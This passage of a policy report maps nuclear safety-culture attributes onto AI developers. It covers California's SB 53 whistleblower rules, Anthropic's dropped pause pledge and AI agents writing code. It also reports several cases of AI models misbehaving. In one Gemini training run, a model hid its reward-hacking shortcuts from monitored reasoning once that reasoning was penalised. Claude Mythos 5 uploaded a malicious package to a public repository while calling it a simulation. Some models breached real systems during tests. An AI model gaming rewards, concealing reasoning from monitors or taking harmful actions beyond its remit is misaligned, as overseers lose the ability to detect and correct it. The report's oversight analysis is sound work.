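The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter considered existing legal protections for whistleblowers too limited, and urged the EU's AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel. California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, and chiefly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report on catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). California put its whistleblower protections for AI workers into the state's Labor Code, in a version that FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* marks as last updated on January 1, 2026.

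The rules protect "covered employees," those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to managers. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Other employees can rely on older California law if they report that a company has broken the statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that none of these protections covers staff whose contracts fall under another jurisdiction's law.

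Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and, as FindLaw shows, update the person who made the report every month. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must share reports and its responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These requirements are the closest AI law has come to a single nuclear attribute, RC.2. The California rule is stricter about timing, since RC.2 calls only for a timely answer, but the rule requires only a "reasonable" process, while RC.2 calls for someone competent to judge the concern and a channel free of line management's influence.

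SB 53 sets a far higher threshold for protected reports than a nuclear plant sets for reports to its corrective action program. An engineer who notices that a colleague skipped part of a safety test could not easily call it a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, and without such a danger would have to believe that it indicated a violation of SB 53 to be protected. The law therefore does little to support the routine reporting of small problems that PI.1 calls for.

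Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous internal channel, but needs "reasonable cause" to believe the danger exists before going to the state's attorney general. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, argued that good faith would be a simpler standard for employees, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. Employees have a practical way to enforce the law, because a court may award attorney's fees to those who sue successfully. As in the nuclear industry, the binding rules cover the treatment of people who raise concerns, and most other parts of safety culture are voluntary.

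### Grades from outside

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, graded nine companies in July 2026. In governance and accountability, the category closest to safety culture, grades ranged from B to F, and four companies failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first overall with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

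The reviewers judge mostly what a company has published or disclosed. In the full report, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), they told Meta to strengthen its whistleblower protections and "align culture with policy." An outsider can read the policy but would need to hear from employees to know whether the culture matches it. The institute does run a survey, but companies answer it, not individual workers. Five companies did so for the previous edition, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The most informative part of the 2010 nuclear survey was workers' opinions of their managers and coworkers, which a company's official answers cannot supply.

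### Whether a company can install a culture

In 2009 the sociologist Susan Silbey criticized engineers for treating culture as a technology to install, like an operating system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies her objection to AI, describing culture as norms and practices shaped by an organization's history and distribution of power. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one when safety demands it, but the decision will stand only if the organization has already chosen to accept a short-term loss to avoid a disaster. Managers who announce a safety culture without changing who can stop a launch may change very little.

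In two of their cases, someone found the danger beforehand, but the warnings didn't prevent the disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's stress test showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. In response, the department changed the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect, because the other participants knew the dissent was a formality.

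Defenders of trait lists can reply that NUREG-2165 describes what people do in a healthy culture and does not claim to produce one. An outsider can check many of the behaviors it describes, such as whether workers stopped when a reading looked wrong or whether someone answered a concern on time. The list also addresses rank, since it covers executives and expects leaders to back workers who stop a job for safety reasons. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend several practices that resemble nuclear attributes, including attention to small anomalies, clear accountability for decisions and protected channels for dissent.

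The reply works when NUREG-2165 is used as information, as it was originally presented. It is weaker when the description carries consequences, as it would under Wasil and colleagues' proposal to make approval depend partly on a culture score. A company that benefits from displaying a behavior has a reason to stage it for the assessor, which makes the behavior poorer evidence of how people act the rest of the time. Describing a missing behavior also may not bring it about, as the NRC found at Browns Ferry.

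The list also leaves Silbey's question about power mostly unanswered. A worker may stop a job under QA.2, but no attribute gives a safety team's objection priority over the chief executive's decision to resume. The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap at Google DeepMind, where it was still unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executive leadership. A company can settle such a dispute in advance by committing to pause development when a model becomes too dangerous. According to the reviewers Axios cites, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments of that kind.

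## Applying the forty attributes to an AI developer in 2026

The mapping in this section is this report's own analysis. About thirty of the forty attributes carry over almost unchanged, because they describe how people report problems, treat each other and explain decisions. Seven need a new technical meaning (LA.2, WP.1, WP.2, CL.1, CL.4, QA.1 and QA.2). The remaining three, PA.1, CL.3 and DM.3, depend on institutions that the AI industry lacks, such as agreed industry standards and licensed operators. This grouping involves judgment, and another analyst might classify a few attributes differently. The table shows how ten of the attributes apply.

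| Attribute | Fit | Nuclear wording in brief | AI counterpart | Evidence an assessor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA.3 | Unchanged | Rewards and sanctions support safety | Pay and promotion do not depend on launch dates alone | What happened to the careers of people who delayed a launch |
| RC.1 | Unchanged | No retaliation for raising concerns | The same, including in contracts with departing staff | Exit agreements; investigations of retaliation claims |
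| RC.2 | Unchanged | A second channel outside line management | A channel staffed by people who can judge technical claims about a model | Time taken to answer; who answered |
| PI.1 | Unchanged | A low threshold for reporting problems | A log of small faults in training, testing and monitoring | A sample of entries and what followed from each |
| CO.2 | Unchanged | Leaders promptly explain the basis for decisions | Reasons for a launch, and what would reverse it | The launch memo and the date staff received it |
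| WP.2 | New meaning | Equipment runs within design margins | A gap between what a model can do and what its safeguards can contain | Test results with their uncertainty; who approved a narrower gap |
| CL.1 | New meaning | The organization learns from events inside and outside | Engineers check their own training code after another company reports an error | Dates of the outside report and of the check |
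| QA.1 | New meaning | Staff understand that complex technologies fail unpredictably | Staff know how training can produce behavior that tests miss | Interviews; files on surprising test results |
| QA.2 | New meaning | People stop when conditions are uncertain | Engineers pause a training run whose results make no sense | A list of paused runs and who paused them |
| DM.3 | Missing institution | One accountable person; licensed operators can make the plant safe | A named person on duty can halt a run or a deployment | Written authority; records of halts and drills |

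The nuclear examples are useful even for attributes that carry over unchanged. In the NRC's example for CO.2, leaders announce "abort criteria" for important operational decisions, the conditions under which they would abandon the plan. Before a launch, an AI developer could tell its staff what rate of successful misuse would make it withdraw the model. Staff could later see whether leaders had kept to that limit.

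WP.2 is much harder to translate. A design margin is the gap between a component's operating conditions and those in which it would fail, and engineers can often state it in degrees or units of pressure. Nobody can yet measure the AI equivalent as precisely. Anthropic (2026) found that some models had clearly approached a capability threshold in its safety policy, but could not establish whether they had passed it. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. An assessor could still ask who may accept a narrower margin and what evidence they need to do so.

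Under QA.1, NUREG-2165 calls for particular care with "activities that could affect reactivity," meaning work that could change the rate of the chain reaction. The nearest equivalent in AI development is any change to what training rewards, because a small mistake there can alter a model's behavior in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal.

DM.3 relies on licensed operators, who have the authority and responsibility to put the plant in a safe condition when something unexpected happens. An AI developer can authorize someone on duty to stop a training run, but it can't give that person a license, which makes a reactor operator answerable to the regulator as well as to an employer. A safe condition is also harder to define for AI. Halting a training run harms nobody outside the company, but abruptly withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on might harm patients.

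### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

Advanced models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the model takes a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. If the grader also penalizes reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

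Google described a run in which this happened. The penalty reached the model's reasoning by accident, according to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while related terms in its reasoning became 61% rarer. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small, and no production model came from it.

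An NRC inspector would probably see a foreseeable failure to meet a standard, since Google's own practice is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The inspector might still dismiss the failure as minor because it affected no released model. If it did become a finding, the label would depend on the cause:

- Procedure adherence (WP.4), if an engineer skipped a required check.
- Documentation (WP.3), if the instructions for setting up the grader were out of date.
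- Change management (LA.5), if someone altered the grading code and nobody reviewed the side effects.
- Operating experience (CL.1), if another company had already reported the same error and Google had not checked for it.

Under the simplified rules of 2026, the inspector would file a failure to use operating experience under Problem Identification and Resolution, and any of the other failures under Human Performance. Google would learn little about the remedy from this classification.

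The published figures measure only the error's effect on the model, so they cannot show which cause applies. They show that Google studied the effect, compared it with another run and told outsiders, as PI.2, CO.3 and CL.1 would partly require. To judge the rest, an assessor would need to know who noticed the error, how long that took, and whether Google then searched its other runs for the same fault. The NRC calls that search an evaluation of the "extent of condition."

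More is known about how a similar error could have happened at Anthropic. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to grading in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models and gone unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had also found a separate, much smaller error of this kind in one of those models. Redwood guessed that many groups had built training tasks in parallel while nobody was responsible for checking all of them. If so, the matching attribute is LA.6, on clear roles, and the people who assigned the work are more at fault than any one engineer.

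Redwood estimated that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to build a fairly reliable process for catching faulty tasks. The arithmetic supports the first estimate. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, the chance is at most about 1%. PI.3 calls for corrective actions that prevent significant problems from recurring, and Anthropic's response to the first error did not meet that standard. Redwood praised the company for reporting the errors, and did not consider them representative of its safety work, because Anthropic's case that its models were safe relied little on reading the models' reasoning.

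OpenAI disclosed that it had also accidentally graded reasoning while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear drop in how well the reasoning could be monitored, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly supports OpenAI's analysis. Such grading evidently does not always cause the damage seen in Google's run, and the strength of the penalty probably matters.

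Three leading developers therefore made the same kind of mistake. Under CL.1, each should have checked its own training code as soon as another reported the problem. The safety report describes Google's run only as an existing run, without giving a date, so it is unclear whether Google missed such a warning.

### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy came close to putting in writing that safety is leaders' overriding priority (LA.4) and that whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof (DM.2). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The version of February 24, 2026 dropped that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic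 recommends for the whole industry. It also introduced public safety goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." Its signatories accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the dropped commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

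The nuclear attributes give these critics good arguments. A promise to stop matters most when stopping is hard, and Anthropic withdrew this one before its models reached the levels where keeping it would have been hardest. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive questioning the sense of unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." Under the NRC's definition, safety is supposed to override pressures such as competition. Anthropic also cited its uncertainty about whether models had passed the thresholds, but under DM.2 uncertainty is a reason for more caution. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted. The public goals have not clearly replaced the promise.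 They were meant to cover alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, but in November Cheng pointed out that the company's list contained no goal for it.

Anthropic argues in its defense that a lone pause could make the world less safe because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The comparison with reactors supports this argument. When one nuclear plant shuts down, the danger there falls and the danger at other plants stays the same. But if Anthropic stops, the public still faces whatever its competitors build, and Anthropic may have less influence over how they build it.

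The company also argued that some of the protections it would eventually have needed were beyond any single developer. It cited a RAND report's judgment that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible." Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels loosely, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent. Some of its conduct also fits DM.2. When it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards. Later in 2026, according to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, it paused its riskiest reinforcement learning after seeing what the training data was teaching its models.

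DM.2 cannot settle the dispute because it assumes that stopping is the safe choice. That is nearly always true for a reactor, but for an AI developer it depends partly on what competitors would do, which is a question about the industry rather than one company's culture. An outsider can infer from the policy change that Anthropic's promises are now weaker evidence of how it would act under pressure, but not whether employees objected, whether leaders answered them, or whether an engineer who found a serious fault could delay a launch.

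Under LA.5, managers planning a major change consider whether it will make people less willing to raise concerns, and under QA.3 leaders invite challenges to their assumptions. An assessor with access to the company could therefore ask for any written dissent from before February 24 and the replies to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions up to July 8, and the assessor could ask for the same records for each. Frequent revision may reflect learning or a gradual lowering of standards, and these records would help the assessor tell which.

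### Few companies and no common measure of harm

The nuclear survey covered 63 sites. A survey of AI developers could hardly include many more than the nine companies the Future of Life Institute graded without adding firms far behind the leaders. With nine companies, a correlation between culture scores and outcomes would have to reach about .67 to be statistically significant. A correlation of .45, as strong as the one between the nuclear survey's score and chemical impurities in 2011, would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.3 to .9, which is too wide to show whether the survey was useful.

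Comparing teams inside a company would reveal little about leadership, because the teams share the same executives. Following each company over time is more promising. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep assessments of culture and governance, extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. That schedule would show whether a company was getting better or worse, even if nobody could reliably rank it against the others.

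AI also has no agreed outcome measure. Every nuclear plant counts unplanned shutdowns, which are hard to hide. The number of errors an AI developer reports depends on how hard it looks for them and how candid it is. Counting the accidental exposures of reasoning would penalize Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for disclosing them, and make any company that never checked look better. A better indicator might be the share of training episodes in which the grader can see the reasoning. Redwood proposed testing for this by changing the reasoning in a sample of episodes, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the score changes. An auditor could run the same test at every company. The test would measure control over one known hazard, which is much narrower than safety culture.

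The lack of an industry body like INPO affects learning as well as measurement. In July 2026 Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, told four developers that their models had breached real systems during its tests. Irregular considered the breaches a single issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), but the four companies disclosed them separately. Google was the last to do so, in September, and its Gemini model had broken into three companies, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Irregular could connect these cases because it had tested all four companies' models. When companies make the same mistake independently, as with the graded reasoning, no supplier can do this. An industry body could require members to report such events in confidence, and then visit them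 to check whether they had acted.

Finally, the knowledge needed for safe operation is less settled in AI than in nuclear power. Reactor procedures rest on decades of operating experience and well-understood physics, so following them closely usually makes a plant safer. AI developers are still working out basic questions, including how much grading makes a model's written reasoning unreliable. A high score for following procedures (WP.4) would mean less at a company whose procedures might be wrong, and challenging assumptions (QA.3) should count for more.

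### When AI agents do the work

The "individuals" in NUREG-2165 are all people, but at AI developers software agents now do much of the work. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The company's daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Google reported that parts of its AI research were becoming automated but people remained involved.

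The agents resemble contractors in some ways. Under PA.1, staff help contractors understand and practice the behavior expected of them, and engineers can do something similar through an agent's instructions. But an agent cannot take personal responsibility, so job ownership (PA.2) and accountability for decisions (DM.3) have to fall on whoever assigned or approved the work. Nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care, so LA.1, on staffing, would have to cover time for review. An assessor could ask how much code reached production without a person reading it. Field presence (LA.2) might mean that managers regularly read samples of what the agents did.

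Applying QA.2 to AI agents requires both a technical safeguard and a responsible person. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. According to Anthropic, the model's reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. A reactor worker who explained away an abnormal reading would make much the same mistake. Developers can train agents to stop in such cases and test whether they do, but the people who gave the agent internet access are responsible for checking which systems it could affect.

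RC.1, which protects people who raise concerns from retaliation, loses its ordinary meaning for an AI agent because an agent has no job to lose. Training incentives still matter, though. In Google's run, penalizing openly discussed shortcuts led to fewer mentions of shortcuts but more shortcuts taken. A manager who disciplines people for reporting problems can expect a similar result. The equivalent precaution for agents is to check whether training penalizes them for reporting a fault or admitting a mistake.

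Surveys also become less informative, since an agent's answers about its workplace may reflect its training more than the conditions there. But agents leave far more complete records than reactor workers do. In February, Anthropic announced a goal of keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. An assessor could use such records to see whether work stopped when something looked wrong. The records would also cover employees, however, who may be slower to put a concern in writing if they know their employer will search it.
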